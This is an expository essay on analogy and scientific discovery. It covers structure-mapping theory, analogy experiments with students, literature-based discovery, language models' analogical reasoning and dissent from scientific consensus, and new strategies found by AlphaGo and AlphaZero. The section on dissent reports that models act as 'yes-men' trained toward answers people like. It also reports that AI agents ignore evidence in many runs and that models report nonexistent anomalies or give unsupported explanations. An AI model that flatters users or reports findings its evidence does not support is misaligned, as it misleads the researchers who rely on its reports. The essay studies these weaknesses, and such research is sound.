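*Structure-Mapping*, by the psychologist Gentner (1983), set out the standard account of how people map one domain onto another in an analogy. She divides knowledge into attributes, which describe one object ("the Sun is yellow"), and relations, which connect two or more ("the planet revolves around the Sun"). Higher-order relations connect other relations ("the planet revolves around the Sun because the Sun attracts it"). To use an analogy, people pair the objects in a familiar domain with those in an unfamiliar one, discard the attributes and carry the relations across. They prefer relations that belong to a connected system, a preference Gentner calls systematicity.

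On this account, the quality of an analogy does not depend on how many features the two sides share. "3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4" is no better than "3 is to 6 as 200 is to 400", although 3 is closer to 2 than to 200. Gentner (2025) reports that researchers now generally accept this view of mapping.

Her main example pairs the Sun with the nucleus and a planet with an electron. The first five rows of the table follow her analysis, and the last two add some physics.

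| In the solar system | In the atom | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Sun attracts the planet | The nucleus attracts the electron | Transfers |
| The Sun is more massive than the planet | The nucleus is more massive than the electron | Transfers |
| The planet revolves around the Sun | The electron revolves around the nucleus | Transfers |
| The Sun is hotter than the planet | The nucleus is hotter than the electron | Does not transfer, because temperature plays no part in the orbit |
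| The Sun is yellow | The nucleus is yellow | Does not transfer, because colour is an attribute |
| Planets attract one another | Electrons attract one another | Transfers but is false, since electrons repel one another |
| Orbits last for billions of years | Orbits last | Transfers but contradicts classical physics, in which a circling charge radiates energy and spirals inwards |

Relative mass and relative temperature both compare the Sun and the planet, but only relative mass transfers, because it is connected to the rest of the system. If the planet were heavier than the Sun, the Sun would revolve around the planet.

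Once the relations match, a result about one domain becomes a prediction about the other. A body of mass *m* that circles at distance *R* in time *T* accelerates at 4π²*R*/*T*². If a force *K*/*R*² holds it in orbit, then

*K*/*R*² = *m* × 4π²*R*/*T*², so *T*² = 4π²*mR*³/*K*.

Kepler had found that *T*² is proportional to *R*³ for the planets, and the mapping predicts the same for electrons. But a planet's mass does not affect its period, because *K* contains that mass and it cancels *m*, whereas an electron's *K* contains electric charges, so *m* remains. The cancellation is peculiar to gravity, and Einstein's equivalence principle explains this coincidence. A careful comparison can therefore be useful even where the two cases differ.

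An inference can follow the rules of mapping and still be false. Gentner calls plausibility "a separate matter", because people would learn nothing new from an analogy that could only yield conclusions they already found plausible.

### Why people miss useful analogies

In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave students a medical problem. A doctor has to destroy a stomach tumour with rays, but rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would affect neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions, so that they add up only at the tumour. About one student in ten found it without help.

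Other students first memorised a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on every road will explode under a large force but not under a small one, so he sends small groups down all the roads at once. In one experiment, the students learned this story along with two irrelevant ones. Of the 12 students then told that one of the stories might help, 11 solved the medical problem. Of the 15 given no hint, only 3 did, and 2 of those gave incomplete solutions and said they had not considered using the stories. The two groups remembered the fortress story equally well.

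When students read only the fortress story, 41% solved the problem without a hint. Starting on the problem before reading the story did not help them notice the connection. In Pedone's (2001) summary of this line of research, about 30% of people solve the problem after reading the story, and roughly another 50% do so after a hint.

The hint did not include how the story corresponded to the problem, so most students could do the mapping themselves. Novick and Holyoak (1991) explain that a gap between performance with and without a hint shows that retrieval is the difficulty. Gentner's theory suggests that retrieval is difficult here because armies and tumours have no features in common that would remind someone of one when thinking of the other. A closer case is easier to recall but less enlightening, because it shares so many features with the problem that people cannot tell which ones matter.

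Analogies can also narrow a search. In another of Gick and Holyoak's experiments, 28% of students who had read no story suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive, compared with 2% of those who had read about the fortress.

### Analogies in working laboratories

These students had known the fortress story for less than an hour, whereas scientists know their subjects for decades. *How scientists think* describes a year Dunbar spent in four leading molecular biology laboratories. He recorded 16 of their meetings, in which the scientists used 99 analogies. Forty compared two things within the same organism, 57 drew on another organism, and only two came from outside biology. One of those two compared a chance result in a DNA-copying procedure to a monkey typing Shakespeare. The scientists used both non-biological analogies for explanation, and all 23 analogies that helped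 them form hypotheses were biological.

They largely avoided the students' retrieval problem by using a database. For 31 of the 57 comparisons with other organisms, they searched for a gene with a similar sequence and a known function, then inferred that their own gene might do the same job. This works because genes with a common ancestor often have both similar sequences and similar functions. Few fields have a database in which surface similarity is such a good guide to deeper similarity.

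Dunbar's subjects rarely remembered their analogies afterwards. Histories of science may therefore omit nearby analogies that helped scientists make a discovery, while including distant ones that helped explain it. *Analogies Out of the Blue*, which compared psychologists' group meetings with their formal talks, also found that the use of analogies changed in settings further removed from the original discovery. According to Dunbar, some historians doubt that the solar system helped Ernest Rutherford discover the structure of the atom, or that an image of a snake helped Kekulé find the benzene ring.

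The evidence casts doubt on whether successful science usually depends on distant analogies, but it bears less on revolutions. The laboratories Dunbar studied were making discoveries within an established framework, and distant analogies might matter more when a framework is failing. At least one physicist did model the atom on astronomy. In 1904 Hantaro Nagaoka proposed that electrons circle a central charge like the rings of Saturn, and he adapted Maxwell's analysis of why those rings are stable. His model failed because electrons repel one another, which makes their ring unstable.

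### Language models on altered tests

Most tests of language models supply both halves of the analogy, so they measure how well a model maps one half onto the other. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, defend their 2023 finding that such models can solve many kinds of text-based analogy without worked examples. The dispute centres on letter-string problems, such as what *ijk* should change to if *abc* changes to *abd*. The expected answer is *ijl*.

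Critics suspected that the models had seen similar puzzles in training. *Response* (2023) reports a test with larger steps between letters and concludes that the claims about OpenAI's GPT-3 "may not be substantiated". Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell used scrambled alphabets and alphabets of symbols in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). For example, if the alphabet begins *m k x b t* and *mkx* changes to *mkb*, then *kxb* should change to *kxt*. On simple problems of this kind, people still did well, but the accuracy of GPT models fell sharply.

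Webb and colleagues replied with evidence that models can also solve the versions with scrambled alphabets. A wrong answer on these is hard to interpret, because a model that understands the relation might still lose its place in the unfamiliar order. Lewis and Mitchell checked separately whether the models understood the new alphabets, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The drop in performance on scrambled alphabets shows that familiarity mattered, but not that the models had no grasp of the relation.

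Tests with more meaningful material reveal a related weakness. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) reviews a benchmark of more than 400 scientific analogies, on which GPT-4 and related models often chose answers with the wrong structure. It also cites a study in which models did as well as children aged 7 to 12 on simple analogies, mostly by choosing words associated with the last term. For example, a model could answer "body is to feet as tree is to what?" with "roots" because that word often appears near "tree". *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) describes a 2024 test in which models did well when analogous stories also looked similar but struggled when the likeness was hidden. The students' failure was different, because they could usually map the fortress story once they knew it was relevant.

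GPT-4 dates from 2023, so much of this evidence concerns old systems. *ARCANA* (Chen, Wang and Wang, October 2026) reported that a range of language models still did clearly worse than people on distant analogies. Its tasks require turning a real object or physical phenomenon into a rule for changing an abstract grid. The result suggests the weakness has persisted since GPT-4, though a model that struggles with grids might do better on scientific problems written in words or equations.

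Retrieval by models has received less attention. The connection in Farmer's case between gravitational waves and images of galaxies is impressive, but both subjects belong to astrophysics. It is more like the nearby analogies in Dunbar's laboratories than an analogy between unrelated fields.

### Searching the literature for connections

Computers have helped with retrieval for decades. In 1986, though, Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, worked by hand, according to *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow*. By comparing the titles of medical articles, he identified fish oil as a possible treatment for Raynaud's disease, which restricts blood flow to the fingers and toes. He connected two sets of reports that nobody had put together: that Raynaud's patients tend to have viscous blood and platelets that clump together, and that fish oil reduces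 both the viscosity and the clumping.

*Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (Swanson, 1989) describes a controlled trial in 32 patients, whose investigators concluded that fish oil may improve tolerance to cold. The trial was small, but it supported a hypothesis that came from reading alone. *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* lists other hypotheses that Swanson found this way, including a link between magnesium and migraine.

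This method, called literature-based discovery, connects a topic A to a topic C through some intermediate topic B. *EpiphaNet* distinguishes two versions. In closed discovery, the researcher already suspects that A and C are connected and looks for B. In open discovery, the researcher starts with only A and looks for both B and C. Neither version is an analogy in Gentner's sense, which would carry a system of relations from one field to another. Swanson joined two facts about blood into a chain. His result was a new treatment within existing medicine, so the method's success is little evidence that it can find new frameworks.

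Open discovery also produces far too many candidates. In *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, Wren (2004) processed 12.9 million medical records and found 10.9 million pairs of terms that appeared together, from a list of 112,805 terms. Those terms can form about 6.4 billion pairs, so 99.8% had never appeared together, and many of these were connected through a third term. Some earlier programs ranked candidates by how many terms they shared with the starting topic.

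Wren objected that this ignores how general a connection is, since general terms share links with a great many others. "Blood", for example, appeared in 17.5% of the records. He therefore scored each direct link by how much more often two terms occur together than chance would predict:

*P*(A and B)/(*P*(A) × *P*(B)).

If two terms each appear in 10% of records, 1% would contain both by chance. If 5% do, the score is 5. Wren then rated an indirect connection by the weaker of its two links. This tended to favour more specific connections, but these can still be trivial or wrong.

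In *Accelerating Innovation Through Analogy Mining* (2017), Tom Hope, Aniket Kittur and colleagues tried to find something closer to true analogies. They described each product by its purpose (the problem it solves) and its mechanism (how it solves it). Crowd workers identified these in product descriptions, and the researchers trained a program to do the same. The program could then search for distant analogies, which they defined as products with similar purposes but different mechanisms. For example, an engineer who needs a solar array that packs into a small rocket might learn from a method of folding paper. The program found analogies more accurately than standard text-matching methods, and people who saw its suggestions were more likely to produce creative ideas.

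*Augmenting Scientific Creativity with an Analogical Search Engine* (Kang, Qian and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to research papers and tested it on scientists' own problems. The most helpful papers matched a scientist's problem at an intermediate level, which fits the finding that unusual combinations of references do best in otherwise conventional papers. A current language model could extract purposes and mechanisms without crowd workers. It could also try to map each result onto the problem, which Kang's system left to the scientist.

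### Judging which analogies to pursue

Mathematicians sometimes know the right analogy long before they can use it. André Weil proved an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for function fields in the 1940s. Mathematicians seeking a proof for the integers therefore already had the analogy, but they still had to decide which parts of it might carry over and spend years finding out.

A poor analogy can generate a poor idea. In Gick and Holyoak's experiment, some students had to solve the general's problem themselves, and 24 proposed sending small groups one after another down a single road. Ten of these 24 then suggested spreading the rays over time, compared with 3 of the other 21 students. The suggestion fails because the healthy tissue receives as much radiation as the tumour. The students may have known this, since they were told to write down every idea, including those they later rejected,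 so the experiment doesn't show whether people can recognise a poor idea.

An analogy with a false consequence can still be worth keeping. Classical physics implied that an electron circling a nucleus would spiral into it in far less than a millionth of a second. In 1913 Niels Bohr kept the orbits anyway and assumed that electrons in certain orbits do not radiate. His model gave the wavelengths of hydrogen's light and became a step towards quantum mechanics, which later abandoned the orbits. Nagaoka's atom was also unstable, but nobody found a repair for it that made such precise predictions. Bohr's analogy proved useful only after he had changed it and calculated the consequences. A machine that could change thousands of flawed analogies and calculate their consequences would not have to judge the analogies well at the start, provided it had measurements to check the results against.

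## Whether language models can dissent from scientific consensus

Bohr kept orbiting electrons in his model of the atom even though accepted physics implied that they would spiral into the nucleus. A language model might be unlikely to contradict accepted theory in this way, because its developers train it to predict what people write and then to give answers that people like. In *The Einstein AI model*, Thomas Wolf (2025) makes this argument from his own experience. He was a straight-A student who could guess exam questions in advance, but was shocked to find that he was a mediocre researcher who struggled to question what he had learned. He fears that AI companies are building "yes-men on servers", since they measure progress with hard questions that have known answers. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying models are "very bad at asking great questions".

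Wolf's examples of breakthroughs do not all involve dissent. Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier turned CRISPR, a known bacterial immune system, into a tool for editing genes without contradicting earlier research. Copernicus did contradict nearly all earlier astronomers, but even he had a precedent in the literature, because Aristarchus had put the Sun at the centre in the third century BC.

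### Continental drift on the evidence of the 1920s

A new paradigm usually begins as a minority position, because the established view has decades of supporting results and the evidence that settles the matter often comes later. In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then drifted apart. The coasts of Africa and South America fit together, and geologists had found matching rocks on both sides of the Atlantic, along with fossils of *Mesosaurus*, a small reptile that could hardly have swum across. Traces of ancient ice sheets in India and southern Africa also made more sense if these lands had once lain together near the South Pole.

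Most geologists explained the fossils by land bridges that had since sunk. Wegener objected that continental rock is lighter than the ocean floor, so a bridge could not sink into it. But the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that the forces Wegener proposed for his own theory, from the Earth's rotation and the tides, were far too weak to move continents. Wegener also relied on measurements that put Greenland's drift away from Europe at more than ten metres a year, hundreds of times its true speed.

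A reader in 1926 could reasonably have thought Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift unlikely. Most geologists accepted drift only in the 1960s, after surveys found matching magnetic stripes on both sides of the mid-ocean ridges, a sign that new sea floor forms there and spreads outwards. An AI system in 1926 could have been useful without believing the theory, but it would have had to keep considering it, as a few researchers did with neural networks, and suggest what to measure.

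### What each stage of training does to minority views

Text prediction preserves minority views in proportion to how often people wrote them down. Suppose a share *q* of the passages on some question take the minority side, and the model gives that side probability *p*. Its average penalty is

−*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*),

which is smallest when *p* = *q*. If 2% of the geology texts from the 1920s endorse drift, a model that continues such texts well will endorse it about 2% of the time. The quality of Wegener's evidence affects this figure only through the number of people it persuaded to write.

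Developers then train the model on example answers and on people's preferences between answers. In a common form of preference training, the model receives a reward *r* for an answer and a penalty of strength *β* for moving away from its earlier behaviour. The best strategy gives each answer a probability proportional to *p*₀*e*^(*r*/*β*), where *p*₀ is its earlier probability. A mild preference among graders can therefore nearly eliminate a view. For example, if a minority answer starts at 10% and the majority answer at 90%, graders score the majority answer one point higher, and *β* is 0.5, the minority answer falls to about 1.5%.

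In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured the narrowing in Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each training stage. They collected 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks and calculated how much they differed in meaning. The table gives each change as a percentage of the original text predictor's variety.

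| Version | Example answers | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons at length first | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero, which skips the first two stages | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Training on example answers reduced the variety of both versions' answers more than preference training did. The effect was largest in Think, whose 2.3 million examples came from only two other models. Think lost nearly four fifths of its variety on a set of questions about contested values. Some loss of variety is desirable, because training also removes wrong answers. On one set of programming problems, only 38% of the loss remained when the researchers compared correct answers alone. These models are small, and variety of meaning is only a rough guide to whether minority scientific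 views still appear in a model's answers after training.

Developers also train models to avoid false statements. In 1926, a grader checking claims against reference works would have marked continental drift as false, along with many claims that really were false. Current models hold to the consensus under some pressure. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested three open models on climate change, vaccines and evolution, and found that they did not shift towards false balance when users voiced doubt. A model that always agreed with users would have given way. Wolf's "yes-men" could defer to the user or to the textbook, but not to both when the user rejects the textbook.

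Because verifiable rewards do not depend on opinion, a model trained with them can be rewarded for correct answers that contradict experts. But nobody had a checker that could have settled the dispute between Wegener and Jeffreys over continental drift. Checkers also do not favour unusual methods. On a set of school mathematics problems, the verifiable-reward stage of training alone removed 37% of the original variety from Instruct, probably because the reward favoured the most common correct strategy.

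### Models given evidence against what they learned

*SciGame* (Zhao, He et al., 2026) gave nine models data from simulated experiments. The data followed either a known scientific law or an altered version of it, such as one with a different exponent. In one task, the model received both formulas and had to choose the one the data followed. In the other, the model had to write the formula without being shown the options, and only the exact formula counted as correct. The table shows success rates for six of the models on 20 classical laws, with four observations each.

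| Model | Chose the real law | Chose the altered law | Wrote the real law | Wrote the altered law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82% | 88% | 67% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 97% | 65% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95% | 95% | 63% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% | 40% | 55% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 92% | 48% | 53% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 37% | 2% | 18% | 0% |

The top three models, all from OpenAI, chose an altered law about as reliably as a familiar one, so they could accept evidence against what they had learned. The other three often could not. Zhao and colleagues also attribute the zeros in the last column to familiar knowledge, but this is less certain. Memory helps a model write the real laws, whereas the altered ones may be too complicated to work out from four observations.

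Given eight observations, Astra wrote formulas for altered versions of laws from papers published in 2026, and these formulas predicted new results within the permitted error 65% of the time. The researchers note that strong models tend to fit a polynomial to the data without finding the law, much as the orbit predictor predicted orbits without Newton's law. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026), an earlier test with altered physics, found that the strongest of eleven models solved only half of the simulated worlds. The models consistently failed where they had to uncover a hidden structure.

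Expectations can also affect how a model reads reports written in words. In *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation*, Zeevi, Jensen and Strome (2026) gave a model invented records from 12 laboratories and asked it to work out which laboratories had accidentally swapped every increase and decrease. Each clue was whether two laboratories that had run the same experiment agreed in their reports. One answer fitted 23 of the 24 clues, and another fitted 22 but agreed better with expected biology.

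When the researchers stated the clues as bare logic, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 found the better-supported answer in 46 of 48 cases. When they presented the clues as laboratory reports, it found that answer in only 13 cases and chose the biologically expected one in 34. Its score rose to 38 when they changed the reports so that biology favoured neither answer. GPT-5.6 Sol was less affected, scoring 31 on the original reports and 37 on the changed ones.

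Claude had some reason for its choice, because established biology is evidence about which records are wrong. The expected answer agreed with 15 to 21 more of the 44 reports. Claude may also have failed to notice which reports it should compare. In another version, the researchers asked Claude to state the problem formally, and it found the better-supported answer in 21 cases. When they added a sentence saying that two laboratories had performed each experiment, it found that answer in 44.

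Models can give too little weight to what they learned, as well as too much. In an experiment from *AutoDiscovery* (2025), a model gave a hypothesis a high probability, then saw 25 statements for it and 25 against. Its estimate fell to 0.51, as if it had known nothing beforehand. A calculation that combined the earlier estimate with the new evidence gave 0.74.

The difficulty extends to longer research tasks. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) analysed more than 25,000 runs by AI agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of the runs and revised a belief after a refutation in 26%. Kuhn found that scientists often ignore anomalies too, so these rates would be easier to interpret if the same behaviour were measured in human scientists.

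### How alike the models' ideas are

If every model proposes the same hypothesis, running more of them will not produce a minority view. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models the same 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with a score of 1 for identical answers. Answers from a single model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases, and answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

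Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the original study compared these similarity scores only with scores for answers to unrelated requests, which are bound to differ. They found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8 even when the answers expressed different ideas. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real uniformity remains. But nobody had collected answers from people, who might also think of rivers. In Schaeffer's sample from 15 newer models, 80.5% of the answers used a river, though others used glaciers, pickpockets and calligraphers. Changing the prompt reliably increased the variety.

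Metaphors are a poor proxy for hypotheses, and the evidence from factual questions is mixed on whether models give different answers. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) found that models with similar overall scores disagreed on a substantial share of the questions in two reasoning tests. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that models' wrong answers differ in competition mathematics, but that on graduate-level science questions all the models sometimes give the same wrong answer because they apply the same convention. Dissent would be most useful on the questions where all the models make the same mistake.

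Discussion between language models may not produce a correct dissent from scientific consensus. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) found that, in 1,414 simulated discussions, networks of models settled on the wrong answer from most starting conditions. They agreed on the right answer less than half the time under every condition.

### The range of topics scientists study with AI

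In January 2026, Hao, Xu and colleagues published *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, an analysis of 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI, and used it to identify 310,957, or 0.75% of the total. They then represented each paper as a point with 768 coordinates, with papers on similar topics close together, and measured how far a batch of papers extends from its centre.

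The typical batch of AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than a batch of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited one another 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, which suggests that they were not forming a new field around it. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations.

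These figures compare papers that used AI with papers that did not, so they do not show that science as a whole has narrowed by 4.63%. AI papers cluster where data are plentiful, and Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect. The study is even weaker evidence about whether language models can dissent, because most of the methods it counted were older ones, such as support vector machines and image classifiers. These methods do not produce arguments for or against a theory, and people choose the topics they are applied to.

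Language models may nevertheless encourage the same caution in their users. Mint describes a Google survey of more than 600 scientists in which almost half said AI pushes them towards safer projects, and only 28% thought it was enabling more speculative work.

### How often a model dissents and is right

Dissent is easy to produce, since anyone can ask a current model for ten theories that contradict relativity. In *Showing Me Your Amateur Breakthrough Is Evidence That It’s Wrong*, the science blogger 4gravitons addresses readers who send him "breakthroughs" they made with AI.

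Ordinary accuracy cannot measure useful dissent. Suppose 10 of 1,000 textbook claims are wrong. A model that accepts them all is 99% accurate and finds none of the errors. A model that disputes 200 claims, including 8 of the wrong ones, finds most of the errors, but only 4% of its objections are correct. One that disputes 5 claims and is right about 3 finds fewer errors, but 60% of its objections are correct. Which of the last two is more useful depends on how much work it takes to check an objection.

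*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closest to measuring this. The researchers placed 12 models in simulated rooms where they could push and throw balls and boxes and build instruments to study them. One room followed ordinary physics. Each of the other 14 had one altered law, for example that two balls rise when they are close together. The researchers did not tell the models that anything was unusual or ask them to look for laws. To count as a discovery, a report had to state the altered law correctly and support it with experiments.

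GPT-6 Astra made a discovery in 16.7% of its runs, and the other 11 models made none. In one room, a red ball started moving while Astra was holding a blue one, and Astra postponed its planned experiment to find out why. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar movement but continued with its plan. Claude Opus 5 also identified the altered law in 16.7% of its runs, but none of its reports passed another language model's check of the evidence. Wegener might have failed a similar check, since he was right about continental drift but wrong about how fast Greenland was moving.

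In the room with ordinary physics, which tested for false dissent, 13 of the 36 reports claimed a nonexistent anomaly or gave an unsupported explanation, though none of Astra's did. One model concluded that a grey tile had less friction because a ball travelled farther on it, but the ball was already moving when the model pushed it.

The results only partly support Wolf's complaint about questions. When Yang and colleagues told Astra that laws might be altered and gave it a clue for each room, its discovery rate rose to just 28.6%, so it failed in most rooms even after being given the question.

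In these experiments, the designers knew the right answer and no experts argued for the wrong one. Nobody appears to have published a comparable figure for real scientific disputes. Researchers could ask models which accepted claims in a field are most likely to fail, record the answers, and count how many of those claims had failed some years later. They could get a quicker result with Talkie-1930, whose training text ends when most geologists still rejected continental drift. They could ask it to rank several hundred claims that scientists accepted in 1930 by how likely each is to be wrong, and check whether the claim that sunken land bridges once joined the continents ranks near the top.

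## New strategies found by game-playing systems

Programs have found strategies in Go and chess that experts had rejected or never considered, mostly through *self-play*, in which a program learns by playing against itself. A program that contradicts expert opinion is useful only if someone can check whether it is right. This is comparatively easy in board games, because people can test whether a disputed move wins more often than the alternatives.

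### How self-play finds moves that nobody taught

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround more territory than their opponent. There are about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, far too many for a computer to check. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* describes how the program of that name narrows the search with two neural networks. A policy network gives each possible move a probability, and a value network predicts the winner from a position. AlphaGo first trained on thousands of expert games to learn how people play, then improved by playing versions of itself.

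The networks guide a *tree search*, which explores possible continuations one simulation at a time. At each position, the simulation follows the move with the highest value of

*Q* + *cP*√*N*/(1 + *n*).

Here *Q* is the move's average result so far, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, and *P* is the policy network's probability for the move. *N* is the number of simulations from this position, *n* is the number of those that tried this move, and the constant *c* sets how much the search explores.

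Suppose *c* is 1 and a conventional move has a probability of 0.5 and an average result of 0.1. An unusual move has a probability of 0.01, and its *Q* is 0 because the search has not tried it yet. The search will simulate the conventional move 187 times before it tries the unusual one. If that first trial gives a result of 0.3, the search then ranks the unusual move higher. But if the unusual move's probability were 0.0001, the search would run about a million simulations before trying it. A policy network that imitates people therefore makes the search slow to consider moves that people would not play.

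AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned without any human games. It started with random weights and searched before every move it played against itself. The search usually chooses better moves than the network alone, because it looks at what happens next. Training then reduces the penalty

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p*,

where *z* is the game's result, *v* is the network's prediction of it, *π* is the share of simulations that each move received, and *p* is the network's probability for that move. The second term is the same kind of logarithmic penalty that developers use to train language models, but the target is the program's own search instead of human text. If the unusual move ended up with 70% of the simulations, training raises its probability from 0.01 towards 0.7, and the next search in a similar position will try it early. The program also adds random noise to the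 probabilities at the start of each search, which gives unlikely moves a chance.

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. AlphaZero also developed many ideas familiar to human players, although it had never seen a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found strong correspondences between human chess concepts and what the network represented.

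### Move 37 and the corner invasion

AlphaGo played Lee in Seoul in March 2016 and won four games out of five. On the 37th move of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's. Players usually avoided pressing down from that height because it lets the opponent take secure territory underneath. Fan Hui, the European champion, first thought the move odd and then beautiful. "It's not a human move," he told *Wired*, as quoted by the blogger rfmcdonald. Lee said he had thought AlphaGo was merely a machine that calculated probabilities, but the move changed his mind and he concluded that "surely, AlphaGo is creative."

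After the match, Google put the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000. This figure doesn't measure how good the move was. Most legal moves on a Go board are very unlikely, and most of them are terrible. If 200 moves each had a probability of 1 in 10,000, people would still play one of them on 2% of their turns. Move 37 was remarkable because it was both unlikely and strong. In *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, Bailey explains that the move's estimated value must have been very high to overcome such a low probability.

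Google gave the same odds, 1 in 10,000, for Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, which helped him win. People can therefore also find strong moves to which a network trained on human games assigns a very low probability. The low estimate may even have contributed to AlphaGo's defeat, because its search would have spent little time on that move.

Move 37 was a response to one position, and the openings of a later version of AlphaGo had a clearer effect on Go theory. Players often begin by placing a stone on a corner's 4-4 point, four lines from each edge. The opponent can take the corner by invading at the 3-3 point, nearer the corner, but this gives the defender a wall of stones facing the centre. Players traditionally believed that the wall was worth more than the corner early in the game. Google DeepMind (2017) listed the early 3-3 invasion among AlphaGo's unconventional but sound innovations.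 Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional, told the American Go Association that AlphaGo had played it in two of 60 online games but about 40 times in a later series of 50 games.

Top Go professionals soon copied the early 3-3 invasion from game-playing systems. An American Go Association article reports that Ke Jie, whom many considered the world's best player, sometimes invaded as early as the third move. A year before, any strong player would have laughed at a weaker one for doing so. The European Go Federation's *A new perspective on the star point and the implications thereof* called this a "potential paradigm shift" but said it was too early to give up the 4-4 point.

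### What professionals learned

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) measured how professional Go play changed, using 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021, taken from the first 60 moves of each game. The study used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to find the best move in every position and compared that move's estimated chance of winning with that of the professional's move. If KataGo's move has an estimated 52% chance of winning and the professional's has 49%, the professional's move scores 100 − (52 − 49) = 97.

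The quality of players' moves had changed little in 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee in 2016 and superhuman programs became available in 2017. To measure novelty, the researchers found the first move in each game that produced a sequence not seen in any earlier game in the database. These moves should come later as the database grows, but after 2016 they began to come earlier. The table shows average move quality, in percentage points, relative to familiar moves before superhuman AI. Its figures combine estimates from a regression that controls for the player and the move number.

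| Period | Familiar moves | Novel moves |
|---|---|---|
| Before superhuman AI | 0 | −0.61 |
| After superhuman AI | +0.60 | +0.50 |

Novel moves improved by 1.11 points and familiar ones by 0.60, so novel moves nearly caught up but did not overtake.

Memorising the programs' moves probably doesn't fully explain why professionals improved. Move quality also rose among the 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and after move 20, when 99% of games have already left every known sequence. It also rose in replies to opponents who had just played a move KataGo didn't recommend. Adding 600,000 moves from games between programs to the historical record hardly changed the trend in novelty.

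These checks make pure memorisation unlikely, but they do not show that novelty caused the improvement. Shin and colleagues leave that question open, and their study had no comparison group of professionals without access to the programs. The measure of novelty also cannot distinguish a new idea like the early invasion from a small variation, since an ordinary move played in an unusual order can count as the start of a new sequence.

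### Extracting concepts from AlphaZero

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for new ideas more directly. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps to solve a task, and represented it as a direction in the space of numbers that AlphaZero's network computes for each position. Their method had three stages.

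1. *Finding candidates.* They collected chess positions in which two versions of AlphaZero of slightly different strength preferred different moves. The search supplied a best line of play and some inferior ones for each position. If *z* is the list of numbers that the network computes for a board, a concept is a list of weights *v*, most of them zero, for which *v* · *z* is higher at each step of the best line than in the inferior lines. For concepts that a good plan avoids, the inequality runs the other way.
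2. *Testing whether the concept is teachable.* They took an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the positions that exemplify the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. A useful concept should help more than training on random positions. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
3. *Testing whether it is new.* They tried to reconstruct *v* from the main patterns in the network's response to AlphaZero's own games, and then from the patterns in its response to human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction. This removed 27.1% of the rest, so about 175 of every 10,000 original candidates would survive both filters.

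Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then tried to solve puzzles based on 13 of the concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts, but nobody told them what the concepts were.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
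| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% correct to 47%. Results improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

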